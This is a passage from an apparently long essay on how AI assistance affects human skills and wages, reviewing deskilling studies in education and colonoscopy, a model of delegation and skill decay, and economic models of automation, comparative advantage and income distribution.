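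How much thinking people still do seems to explain much of the disagreement between experiments. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles with a simulated assistant and then without it. Their performance alone depended more on how much of the reasoning they had done themselves than on how often they had asked for help. A researcher looking for harm can choose a task in which the AI supplies what is later tested, while one looking for benefits can choose a task in which it supplies background. Both kinds of task are common in real life, so the average over all experiments is less useful than it looks.

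### Experts and the colonoscopy studies

Experiments on learners do not settle what happens to experts who stop using a skill. The best evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems now mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared 795 examinations the doctors did without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with 648 they did without it in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

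Critics replied that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects their objections. Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly, and neither did the detection of advanced growths, which would be odd if the doctors had lost skill. The doctors might have kept their skill but looked less carefully, knowing that the AI usually helped. That would also be a problem for patients but would need a different remedy.

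Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3%, then 26.7%, then 27.2%, with no significant change. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' rates before and after using AI were practically the same, so the doctors had neither lost nor gained skill.

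This is better evidence than the Polish study because the researchers planned the comparison in advance, but it can't rule out a modest loss. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. The trial had no group that worked without AI throughout, so ordinary improvement over the roughly two years these doctors took to finish could have hidden some loss. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a study in Kraków, found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on measures of quality, but it used past records from only six doctors.

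### Months and years

Short experiments cannot show whether losses grow or fade, and few studies have run longer. *The word permanent isn't in the paper* (2026), a blog post, describes a randomised trial by Barcaui in which Brazilian business students who had studied with ChatGPT scored 11 percentage points lower on a memory test about six weeks later. The post objects to calling such effects permanent, since the trial followed students for only that long. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) mentions an experiment by Rani and colleagues that lasted several weeks. Participants' accuracy just after using AI declined from week to week, but the experiment had no comparison group without AI.

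Autor and colleagues (2026, also summarised by Yao) ran a three-month experiment with patent lawyers. In a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used AI did better than the control group. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did very well or very badly, apparently because some had learned from the AI while others had let it do the work for them.

A much longer study, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), covers 30 months and uses the homework and exam marks of 26,811 pupils in one Chinese county. It compared the change in pupils' marks after they started using AI, by their own report, with the change over the same months among pupils who never used it. After about six months, AI users had 18% higher homework marks and took 45 minutes over an assignment instead of 64. Their marks in monthly exams without AI were 20%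 lower. Among pupils who had used AI for two years or more, marks were 18% lower in the college entrance exam and 24% lower in the senior high school entrance exam.

About four-fifths of the users appeared to hand their homework to the AI, since they finished it faster than even the quickest pupils without AI and then did badly in exams. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users lost little. Most of the harm seems to come from pupils skipping exercises, so they are failing to acquire skills rather than losing them.

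A 20% fall is very large, equal to 1.4 standard deviations, and would take an average pupil to about the 8th percentile. Averaging over seven to nine subjects inflates this figure by making pupils look more alike than they are. In a single subject the effect is about half as large, enough to take the average pupil to around the 24th percentile. Pupils were not randomly assigned to use AI, so some of the fall could have another cause. For example, a pupil who loses interest in school might start using AI and stop studying in the same month. Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five pupils in their sample fell by more than 20% in six months without using AI. The two groups also had nearly identical marks before adoption. This is good evidence, but it would not rule out a cause that nearly always accompanied AI use, such as a pupil's first smartphone. The evidence from entrance exams is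 weaker, because each pupil sits them once and the researchers had no earlier trend to check.

The loss also seems to be shrinking. Pupils who had used AI for five months were about 25% behind in early 2023 and about 16% behind by June 2025, possibly because pupils or teachers were adapting.

Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. He could not observe AI use directly, so he inferred it from patterns such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. Among ordinary users, a one-standard-deviation increase in this pattern was associated with gaining about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT's release, or 6% of their average gain. The link was weaker and not significant among users who had reached elite contests that ban AI. Within that group, those who had started programming in the AI era and moved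 furthest towards the pattern did somewhat better in the contests, although this result was borderline (p = 0.055). Yao attributes this to the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI and so admitted people who had practised with AI but not those who had used it instead of practising. This is plausible, but talented programmers also solve more problems at the first attempt, so the pattern may reflect talent rather than AI use.

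### A model with two endings

If some users gain skill while others lose it, a small early difference between them might grow. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, show mathematically how this could happen. They consider a person who faces many similar tasks. Her skill θ lies between 0 and 1, where 1 is the best possible performance, and she delegates a share p of the tasks to an AI system with skill θₐ. Two equations describe how her skill and her delegation change over time:

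dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

In the first equation, (1 − p)(1 − θ) is the skill she gains from practice, which is larger when she does more of the tasks herself and when she has more left to learn. The term Δpθ is the skill she loses from disuse, and Δ sets how strong the decay is. In the second equation, (1 − θ)² measures how far her work falls short of perfect, and (1 − θₐ)² does the same for the AI. She delegates more when her work is worse than the AI's and less when it is better, and κ sets how quickly she adjusts. The factors in front of the brackets keep skill and delegation between 0 and 1.

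If she always delegates the same share of tasks, her skill θ settles at a single level, where practice balances decay. With a decay strength of 2 and one task in five delegated, 0.8(1 − θ) = 0.4θ, so her skill settles at about 0.67. If she adjusts her delegation to results, there are two stable states, one with full skill and no delegation and the other with no skill and full delegation.

A saddle point lies between them, where she could stay in theory, but almost any nudge would send her towards one of the stable states. Neither delegation nor skill changes at this point, so her skill must equal the AI's and practice must balance decay. With an AI skill of 0.5 and decay strength 2, that means 0.5(1 − p) = p, so delegation p is 0.33. With an AI skill of 0.8, it means 0.2(1 − p) = 1.6p, so p is 0.11. The boundary between the two outcomes is a curve through this point. Anyone who delegates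 more than the level on the curve for her skill ends with no skill, and anyone who delegates less ends with full skill. The curve rises with skill, so a beginner can delegate less than an expert before ending up with no skill.

A person with skill 0.5 who delegates 20% of her tasks to an AI with skill 0.5 is below the limit of 33% and will end with full skill. If the AI's skill is 0.8 instead, she is above the limit and will end with no skill, because the limit is 11% for someone with skill 0.8 and cannot be higher for someone with skill 0.5. At first her skill grows at the same rate in both cases, because the first equation does not contain the AI's skill. But with the better AI she delegates a little more each week, until she practises too little to maintain her skill. She would have no warning from her results, since the AI does better work than she could.

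Huang and Vishnoi did not calibrate the model to real people, so a limit of 33% or 11% is not a guide to how much anyone should delegate. The extreme outcomes also depend on simplifications. In a variant where the person learns something by studying the AI's work, her skill in the bad state settles above zero. If that learning is half as strong as the decay and the AI's skill is 0.8, she ends at about 0.27. Their simulations also produce two outcomes under several other changes to the model.

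A more serious limitation is that in the model anyone who keeps practising eventually reaches perfection and so overtakes the AI. Huang and Vishnoi use this to prove that a person who starts below the AI's level, and adjusts how much she delegates according to her results, will in the long run do worse work with AI than without it. If no amount of practice would make her as good as the AI, she would still lose her skill, but her work would be permanently better with AI. The loss would then matter only if she needed the skill for something besides the work itself.

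The evidence fits the model only loosely. In the Chinese county, younger pupils lost more than older ones, as one would expect if beginners are more fragile. But high achievers also lost more than others, although the model makes them harder to tip over. The patent lawyers who did very well and those who did very badly may be on opposite sides of a boundary, but differences in diligence would produce the same pattern. To test the model, researchers would have to record how much people delegate over many months, give them occasional tasks without AI, and see whether people who start on opposite sides of the estimated boundary diverge. Huang and Vishnoi have so far tried their procedure only on synthetic data.

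### Which skills are worth keeping

People have given up many skills, such as shoeing horses, without regret. If AI is always available and does a job well, losing the skill may not matter. Yao accepts this for routine skills, but thinks the argument fails where AI is weak or absent. There are four reasons a person might still need a skill that AI has.

A worker might need to keep a skill in order to supervise the AI that has taken over the work. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, consultants who used GPT-4 on a task beyond its abilities were 19 percentage points less likely to find the right solution than those who worked without it, so somebody has to be able to catch its errors. Better AI will make fewer errors, and other AI systems can look for the rest. But somebody still has to judge whether the results are acceptable, and as Bainbridge saw, this takes a different skill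 from checking every step. A bank manager can tell that a loan book is too risky without adding up the columns. Nobody has shown whether people can develop that judgement without first spending years on the detail. Bainbridge thought they could not, because people come to understand a process by working on it. If she was right, automating junior work will eventually leave organisations short of good supervisors.

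She might need the skill to take over when the AI fails, but in fewer cases than people tend to assume. Where stopping is safe and causes little disruption, the machine can shut itself down. A reactor fault that develops within seconds is too fast for anyone to act, and Bainbridge held that if automatic protection is not possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Human skill matters in the cases between, where stopping is dangerous or disruptive and people have at least some minutes to act. An aircraft in flight is one example. Another is a hospital allocating beds, since it cannot close until its software works again.

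A child might need a skill that machines already have in order to learn something else. Liu and colleagues concede that a calculator can do fractions, but argue that a child who does not understand fractions cannot go on to algebra. The gradual fall in the Chinese pupils' marks is consistent with this, as each topic they skip makes the next one harder. But this argument justifies learning fractions only if algebra is worth learning for some other reason.

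Finally, she might simply value the skill. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. All the operators gained was a more interesting night and perhaps the knowledge that they could still run the plant. Skill also gave them standing, inside and outside work, which they could lose even if their pay stayed the same. Chess players still train, though computers have long been able to beat them. Computers have even helped them improve, by about 11 rating points a year according to a study by Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), which Yao cites, though players at world-champion level did not improve.

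These reasons differ in how many people need to keep a skill. A few well-trained specialists can supervise a system and take over from it, as long as someone keeps training new ones. The basics that lead to other skills have to be taught to nearly everyone, because nobody can tell which children will become specialists.

### Practice and tutoring

Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) discusses a similar reserve requirement, under which an organisation sets work aside so that people stay able to check what its machines do. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, reserving a fixed share of work for people stops the decline in skill, because they no longer delegate more each time the AI improves. But they may do the reserved work worse than the AI would. Someone who always delegates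 one task in five settles at a skill of 0.67. If the AI's skill is 0.8, the loss of quality on each task she keeps is nearly three times the AI's (0.11 against 0.04). In medicine, it is hard to justify giving some patients worse care so that doctors stay in practice.

Simulators avoid that problem. Bainbridge thought a very simple simulator was enough to teach how a process behaves, although people need a realistic and expensive one to practice fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can prepare people for a fault that nobody has thought of, so she advised teaching general problem-solving strategies rather than set responses.

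An AI tutor that gave learners hints instead of answers removed the harm in the Turkish experiment, but a school that provides one cannot stop its pupils from opening an ordinary chatbot at home. Most of the AI users in the Chinese county chose quick answers. Liu and colleagues therefore regard tutoring modes and limits on use as temporary fixes, and want companies to build assistants designed to support what people can do without them. They do not explain why companies would do so if users prefer answers.

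Exams without AI give pupils a reason to use it for learning. A committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested allowing unrestricted AI use on assignments in courses whose main assessment bans it, and the results for Yao's programmers are consistent with that advice. But an exam only works as an incentive if pupils connect it with how they study. Most of the Chinese pupils who used AI outsourced their homework to it, even though they faced exams that would decide their futures. Perhaps, like the Turkish students, they thought they were learning, though the American undergraduates who used ChatGPT estimated its effect on their scores fairly accurately. Frequent short tests without AI would let pupils find out whether they are learning while they still have time to change how they study.

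Nobody yet knows how much practice people need to keep their skills. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* proposes a trial that gives teams an AI tool in random order, so that at any time some have used it longer than others. Researchers would test everyone's skill before the tool arrives and periodically afterward without it. They could also give some teams extra training to see whether it prevents a decline. Such a trial would take years, and the companies best placed to run it have the least reason to, since it would delay the tool for some of their staff. They would also have to act on the result, which could be expensive. Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the most spending on training people to do so.

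## The economic role of human work

People who keep a skill, such as running a plant by hand, earn income from it only if somebody pays for it. So far, most people have been able to find paid work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital, has stayed close to 60% in the United States for over a century. Over the same period, machines took over most farm work, much factory work and nearly all arithmetic.

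### Why past automation left work for people

Automation pushes wages down by displacing workers, who then compete for the tasks that remain. It also pushes wages up by making those tasks more valuable, because the machines' cheap output is useful only in combination with them.

Suppose a tailor needs six hours to weave the cloth for a coat and two hours to sew it, so she makes one coat a day. A power loom then takes over the weaving, and she can sew four coats a day. If coats now sell for half as much and cloth is nearly free, she earns twice what she did. If unemployed weavers take up sewing and the price falls below a quarter of the old one, she earns less than before. Over the last two centuries, the increase in output has usually outweighed the fall in price, though not for every tailor or in every decade.

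People also found new kinds of work. The economics writer Noah Smith notes in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that nobody worked in digital media marketing or dance therapy in 1950, and that the median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974 after inflation. Radiology may be a current example of this process. Algorithms have surpassed radiologists at reading chest X-rays, but radiologists still talk to patients, coordinate with other doctors and judge whether an abnormality needs treatment, as Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* describes.

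All of this depends on there being some tasks that machines cannot do. In *The economics of transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek argues that no economic law makes technology create jobs, and that it did so only while people were the bottleneck. A calculator could do a sum, but a person had to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues observe that AI systems can increasingly do both. New jobs may not preserve a role for people either. Korinek and Donghyun Suh regard a new job as a new combination of existing mental operations. Writing prompts for an AI system, for example, consists of defining what you want, reading the result, judging it and deciding whether to try again. If machines can already do each of these, they can do the new job as soon as it exists.

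### Horses and tractors

Wassily Leontief compared workers with farm horses in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (Leontief, 1979). As tractors replaced horses, the harvest per remaining horse rose, so by the usual measure horses became more productive until there were none left. Telephone companies had once needed several thousand operators for a million long-distance calls, and by 1979 they needed a few dozen. Leontief noted that output per operator would become infinite on the day the last one was dismissed. Rising output per worker therefore doesn't prove that workers are safe, and people who cite it should look at what is happening to the number of workers and their pay.

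Leontief soon compared workers with horses more directly. In a 1982 passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), he wrote that computers were taking on white-collar work and that human labour would probably not remain the principal factor of production. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), he wrote that the role of human labour would shrink as that of horses had. A longer version on the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) includes his reason, that a machine can in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions. Horses were not moved to other work. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, the number of horses in the United States was 70% below its peak by 1950 and 85% below by 1960.

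One reply to the comparison between workers and horses is that horses could do little except pull things, whereas people can learn almost anything. This argument worked for tractors, but it fails for machines that can learn the same things. Smith argues that horses were displaced because the resources they needed, mainly city land for stables and people's time to look after them, had more profitable uses. On this view, the danger is that people will lose access to land and energy, and they would not become obsolete merely because machines were better at every task.

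Leontief gave the third reply himself: "human beings are not horses". Unlike horses, people can reason, own tractors and, in a democracy, vote. These replies explain why people might live well after machines replace them at work, but they do not show that anyone will still want their labour.

Leontief thought that technological unemployment was about to change from a benign form, in which people chose shorter hours, into an involuntary one. The American working week in manufacturing had fallen from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s and then barely moved for thirty years. His prediction was at least early, because high unemployment has not since become a lasting problem. Barnett (2025) acknowledges this in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, but argues that the future could be different.

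### Wages that rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model how wages change as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do every task people can. They divide work into small tasks and rank these by complexity, roughly the amount of computation a machine needs to do them. At any time, machines can do every task below some level of complexity, which rises over time, and only people can do the rest. The tasks are complements, so having plenty of one cannot easily make up for a shortage of another, just as extra bricks cannot make up for missing windows.

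Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital and A the level of technology, with one unit of labour. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, which is the value in their simulations, their equations become:

output = A / [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²]

wage = A × {(1 − Φ) / [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²]}²

The table applies these to an economy with A = 1 and K = 10, so it has ten times as much capital as labour.

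| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages rise at first because people concentrate on the tasks that hold back everything else. Once more than about 70% of tasks are automated, wages fall because too many people are crowding into too few tasks. At 10/11, or about 91%, labour is as plentiful in the human tasks as capital is in the automated ones, so firms gain nothing from using a worker rather than a unit of capital. The wage has then collapsed to A, the return on a unit of capital, rather than to zero. This happens even though people still have the remaining 9% of tasks to themselves.

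The amount of capital changes too. Automation makes investment more profitable, and the added capital makes labour scarcer again, so wages depend on whether capital grows fast enough to offset automation. If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, wages can keep growing. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, wages grow in the long run as long as the share of tasks left to people shrinks by less than 18% a year, and they grow fastest if it shrinks by 9%. In the business-as-usual scenario, the share shrinks by 1% a year, and both output and wages grow by about 2% a year.

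If there is a limit to how hard tasks can be, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse, however much people save. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation after 20 years and after 5. In the 20-year scenario, wages grow slightly and then collapse before machines can do everything. In the 5-year scenario, they collapse after about 3 years. Their starting values imply that wages would fall about 64% from today's level while the economy grew by 18% a year. In another scenario, machines quickly take over many tasks but an endless supply of harder ones remains. Wages collapse as in the 5-year scenario, then begin to recover around year nine, once there is enough capital. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) therefore warns that wages may fall if automation is too fast, even if it is never complete.

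Two extensions have opposite effects on wages. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, capital cannot grow fast enough and wages eventually fall, even when task complexity has no limit. If AI also automates research, productivity (A) rises, and wages fall to a higher level than they otherwise would. Korinek and Suh consider both effects likely but have no model that combines them.

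The argument for a limit is that the brain has finite computing capacity, so the tasks it can do have finite complexity. This seems right, although it leaves open how soon machines will reach that limit, and society might choose to reserve some tasks for humans. The model's assumption that one household represents everybody and owns all the capital matters more in practice. Because that household owns all the capital, its total income rises when wages collapse, but real households own very different amounts of capital.

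### The price of a replacement

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that computers can do any work, given enough computing power (or "compute"). He divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. The economy cannot keep growing unless bottleneck work either grows too or becomes infinitely valuable. His examples are producing food and energy, logistics, science and defence. Supplementary work can stay the same size while the economy grows. He suggests this includes arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support, court work and possibly academic economics.

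He proves that computers eventually take on all of the bottleneck work. If they did only half of it and people did the rest, the computers' half would grow with the supply of compute while the people's half stayed fixed. The economy would soon have far too little of the people's half relative to the computers', and moving some compute to it would raise output. People may keep some supplementary work, but only because compute is more useful elsewhere.

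A worker's wage is then set by the cost of the compute that could replace her. If a machine can replace an hour of a plumber's time with compute that rents for $30, the plumber earns $30. If her work were supplementary and still done entirely by people, she would earn less than $30, because otherwise someone would automate it. The economy grows with the amount of compute, but the compute needed to replace a person does not, so wages level off and the labour share of income tends to zero. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ calculations per second for a human brain, which comes to at most 10²⁸ for ten billion people. Once the world's computers reach 10³⁰ calculations per second, the labour share cannot exceed about 1%. He puts present capacity at about 10²¹ and the long-run potential as high as 10⁵⁴.

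Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If they did, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce and be better off. Individual workers' wages can still fall, and the proof requires that compute and human skill be the only scarce inputs. If the workers in the zone need land that is also in demand for data centres, they may not be able to afford it. Restrepo thinks AI would help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and land rents together would still rise. Tenants, however, would not receive those rents and could be worse off.

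This is consistent with the collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because the two papers start from different points. Restrepo's economy before AGI has no compute. In the table above, the final wage also equals the wage before any automation, and the people who lose are those who were earning 4.7 at the peak. Restrepo's model has such losses too. If firms have plenty of compute and are waiting only for better algorithms, a worker's wage drops suddenly when the last of her tasks becomes automatable. If compute is scarce, each wage changes gradually and total wages rise throughout.

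### What comparative advantage guarantees

Optimists often argue that people will always have work because of comparative advantage, the principle that people should do the work for which they give up the least, even if someone else is better at it.

| | Reports per hour | Meals per hour | Reports given up per meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The computer is better at both writing reports and cooking, but the person should cook. If she cooks for an hour instead of writing, she produces one fewer report and two more meals. The computer can then cook two fewer meals and use the tenth of an hour this frees to write ten reports. Total output rises by nine reports, and the number of meals stays the same.

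Nobody will pay more for the two meals she cooks in an hour than it costs to have a computer cook them, which is a tenth of the price of a computing hour. She therefore earns at most $5 an hour if a computing hour costs $50, and at most 50 cents if it costs $5. She may earn less if there are so many cooks that computers stop cooking, but never less than she could get for her one report, which is a hundredth of the price of a computing hour. Restrepo's ceiling on wages is the same calculation with more kinds of work.

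At 50 cents an hour, she can still buy two of the computer's meals with an hour's work, since they now cost only 25 cents each. But that price covers only the cooking. If her room and the raw ingredients still cost $20 a day, she has to work four hours a day to pay for them at $5 an hour, and 40 hours a day at 50 cents. Comparative advantage guarantees that she can do something useful at some wage, but not that she can live on that wage. *Why I'm worried about job loss* adds that comparative advantage does not determine the number of jobs or who gets the profits.

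Barnett explains why the room might even become more expensive. Adding many AI workers is like greatly increasing the supply of labour, which lowers wages unless capital and technology keep up. Capital can grow along with the workforce, but land can't. If land accounts for 10% of production in the standard formula he uses, wages fall by about 7% each time the economy doubles both its workers (human and AI) and its capital, so ten doublings cut wages in half. Better technology can outweigh this for a long time, but Barnett expects progress to run into physical limits eventually. Productivity growth of 1% a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

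Before the Industrial Revolution, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because people starved and labour became scarcer. AI workers remove that floor if they need less energy than people do. Barnett guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. The model does not predict dates, so these odds are his own judgement.

### Will computing power stay scarce?

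Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at everything, but argues that people will still have work because there will always be more valuable uses for compute than doing their jobs. In his example, an AI doctor produces $1,000 of value in an hour-long appointment and a human doctor $200, but the same compute would produce $2,000 if it did electrical engineering, so the hospital should hire the human. If compute gets cheaper, he argues, society gets richer, demand for AI rises, and buyers with the most valuable uses still outbid those with the least valuable ones. He expects that people who could afford anything would readily pay $300 for a haircut.

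Comparative advantage can support wages only if building more compute does not use up its best applications. In Smith's example, using AI as the doctor adds $800 of value. If engineering work became so plentiful that an extra hour of it was worth $700, the hospital should switch to the AI. In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI* (Am I Stronger Yet?), Steve Newman objects that Smith's argument rests on simplifying assumptions that fail in this setting. The most doubtful is that the number of competitors is limited. A country that trades with Portugal cannot build more Portugals, but chip makers can build more chips whenever a chip earns more than it costs. Smith replies that chip factories are very expensive and that their cost has doubled about every four years.

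Recent estimates give some support to both. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* includes an October 2026 estimate that chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million copies of a frontier model at once. An AI agent can work 168 hours a week, so that equals the working time of roughly 140 to 720 million people on 40-hour weeks, compared with a world workforce of more than three billion. If these were the only AI workers, there would be plenty left for people to do. But the same chips could run billions of copies of efficient open models. In September 2026 Epoch AI also estimated that the price of a given level of AI performance had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, an hour of human work that AI can replace for $50 today would cost about $4 to replace in a year and 30 cents in two years.

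This fall in price is a problem for Smith's argument even if chips stay expensive. If better algorithms let the computer cook 200 meals an hour rather than 20, the person's two meals save only a hundredth of a computing hour, and her maximum wage drops from $5 to 50 cents while a computing hour still costs $50. Her maximum wage is the amount of compute it takes to replace her multiplied by its price, so Smith may be right about the price of compute but wrong about wages.

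He also says that he is describing a possibility. Only AI is limited by compute, but people and data centres both need energy and land, and owners of AI could bid up the prices of these until other people cannot afford food. He compares this to the farms that take most of the Colorado River's water, sometimes at the expense of households. He expects governments to step in and favours laws that limit how much land and energy AI can use.

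### Work people want from people

Even if machines can do everything, customers may sometimes want a person. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas of Google DeepMind and Phil Trammell of Epoch AI, includes the "relational sector" among its first candidates for what will stay scarce. This sector could include care, sport, art, religion, political representation and legal responsibility, but these differ in how many people they could employ.

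In sport and much of art, the human performance is the product. People still watch human chess players, although a phone can beat them. But a few performers can entertain millions, so most people who would like to live from sport or music cannot. Political representation and legal responsibility need someone whom others can vote out, sue or send to prison, so a machine cannot fill these roles. But one lawyer can sign for the work of a thousand machines, so these roles would not employ many people either. Care could employ more people because a nurse or companion can attend to only a few at a time. Religious work falls in between, since a priest can preach to hundreds but hears one confession at a time.

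Korinek and Suh call the work of priests, judges and lawmakers "nostalgic jobs" when people choose to keep it human. They give two reasons why that choice may not last. If AI judges were demonstrably fairer, it would be hard to defend leaving defendants to human ones. A robot priest might also become impossible to tell from a human one. Restrepo has a similar doubt about care. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI system were as good as the best in the world, available at any hour and never tired. Many people would probably choose the system when they want a result, such as a correct diagnosis. They have more reason to refuse it when they want a relationship, because they value someone choosing to spend time with them.

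For such work to employ half of all people for 30 hours a week in one-to-one services, the average person would have to buy 15 hours of other people's time every week. That is a lot, though it could include teaching, nursing, hairdressing and coaching. Restaurants and classes serve several customers at once, so they would need more customer hours to support the same number of jobs.

Whether the jobs would pay well depends on how people spend money as they get richer. If human services are complements to machine-made goods, people with more cheap goods will want more human company to go with them, and even a small human sector could support good wages. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages stay above the return on capital as long as people keep more than one task in 11 when capital is ten times as plentiful as labour, or more than one in 101 when it is a hundred times as plentiful. But if human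 services are pleasant extras, they are supplementary work in Restrepo's sense, and machines that offer something nearly as good for less will limit what people can charge. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, and the answer may differ for each service.

Total wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. If the economy grew tenfold and the labour share fell from 60% to 10%, total wages would still be two-thirds higher than before. The more serious difficulty is finding customers. If 1% of people owned everything, each of them would need a staff of 50 to employ half of the population. Some aristocrats lived like this, but it seems a poor way to organise a whole society. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that people still keep horses for fun, though there are far fewer horses than before the car. If income were spread widely, ordinary people could afford to buy one another's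 time. The market for human services is therefore probably not a substitute for sharing the income from machines, since it depends on that income reaching many people.

### Income without wages

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse, perhaps below subsistence, but most people to become vastly better off because they also have income from investments, which full automation would make far more productive. They published the essay on the site of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but it is consistent with the models above. In the earlier table, someone who owns an average share of the capital ends with an income of 11, while the income of someone who has only wages falls from 4.7 to 1.

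A government could close that gap with a payment to everyone. To bring the person with only wages back to 4.7, it would need about 37% of all income from capital. Many countries already tax at such rates, but this tax would fall on the savings that build capital, so it would slow growth. The larger practical problem is timing. Korinek warns that present tax systems rely on labour income, and a government that waits until wages have collapsed will have lost much of its revenue just as it needs more.

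Restrepo suggests distributing the income from compute either through a universal income or by treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing out its returns. Alaska does something similar with oil, paying residents a yearly dividend from a public fund. A fund like this has to buy its assets or receive them from the state, and shares in AI companies are much cheaper to buy before those companies automate the economy than afterwards. People may also find it easier to defend a share they own than a benefit that each new parliament can cut, although either could fail if people lost their political influence along with their jobs.

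Leontief preferred to share the remaining work by shortening the working week, with public payments to keep the incomes of working families rising. He pointed to European countries that already topped up the pay of people on reduced hours. Sharing work keeps more people in a job, but if compute limits the hourly wage, someone who works half as long earns half as much, and the payments have to make up more of the difference every year. Leontief opposed slowing down technology. Korinek and Suh calculate that a planner who holds back automation can keep wages growing exponentially. This reduces output only slightly at first, but the country eventually gives up almost all of the output it could have had. Holding back automation would make little sense if the country could instead tax the extra output and distribute some of it.

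International transfers would be harder. If customers abroad replace a country's call centres with an AI system that runs elsewhere, the country loses the wages and has no new profits to tax. Its government may then depend on what foreign governments or companies are willing to give, and its citizens cannot vote in those countries.

### What present evidence can settle

The late-2026 measurements of what AI systems can do are mixed. Neither these measurements nor workplace studies, such as the call-centre study, show what would happen to wages if AI could do everything, because AI could not do everything when the data were collected.

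Employment figures have the same limitation. Steady total employment and rising wages occur both in Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario and in the early years of their 20-year scenario. An economist at the 50% row of the table would see wages at more than three times their starting level and still rising, and would have no reason in the wage data to expect the later fall.

A drop in hiring of young programmers would also be hard to interpret. In Restrepo's model, a worker's wage can fall for a while as computers take over one of her tasks, then recover after she moves to others. But a fall in her wage could also mean that she has no other task to move to. A study of total employment and a study of young programmers could therefore reach opposite conclusions and both be right, because one may measure the gain to workers whose tasks remain and the other the loss to workers whose tasks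 have gone.

Low adoption is also weak evidence that AI will have little effect. Korinek and Suh consider what happens when a task can be automated but firms have not yet built the specialised computers it needs. People keep doing the task, and their wages fall gradually as the computers arrive. Firms also need time to change how they work. During this period, capable AI would have only modest effects on jobs, and the figures would look much the same if AI were far less useful than its makers think.

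Some measurements could distinguish these cases better than the headline figures. Researchers could track whether displaced workers' next jobs pay as well, and whether firms give newly invented tasks to people or to AI from the start. They could also compare wages in an occupation with the price of the compute needed to replace its workers. If programmers' pay began to move with the price of AI programming, that would suggest that Restrepo's ceiling had started to apply to them. It would be much weaker evidence about nurses, whose tasks are different and may take far more compute to automate.

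## Enhancement of human abilities

With AI, a programmer may finish in a day what once took her a month, even if her pay follows the price of AI programming. Whether AI has enhanced her abilities depends on what she contributes, and a good test is what the result would lack if the AI had worked alone. She contributes something if she notices that the customer has asked for the wrong program, which the AI alone would have built, but not if she only passes on the request and sends back the program.

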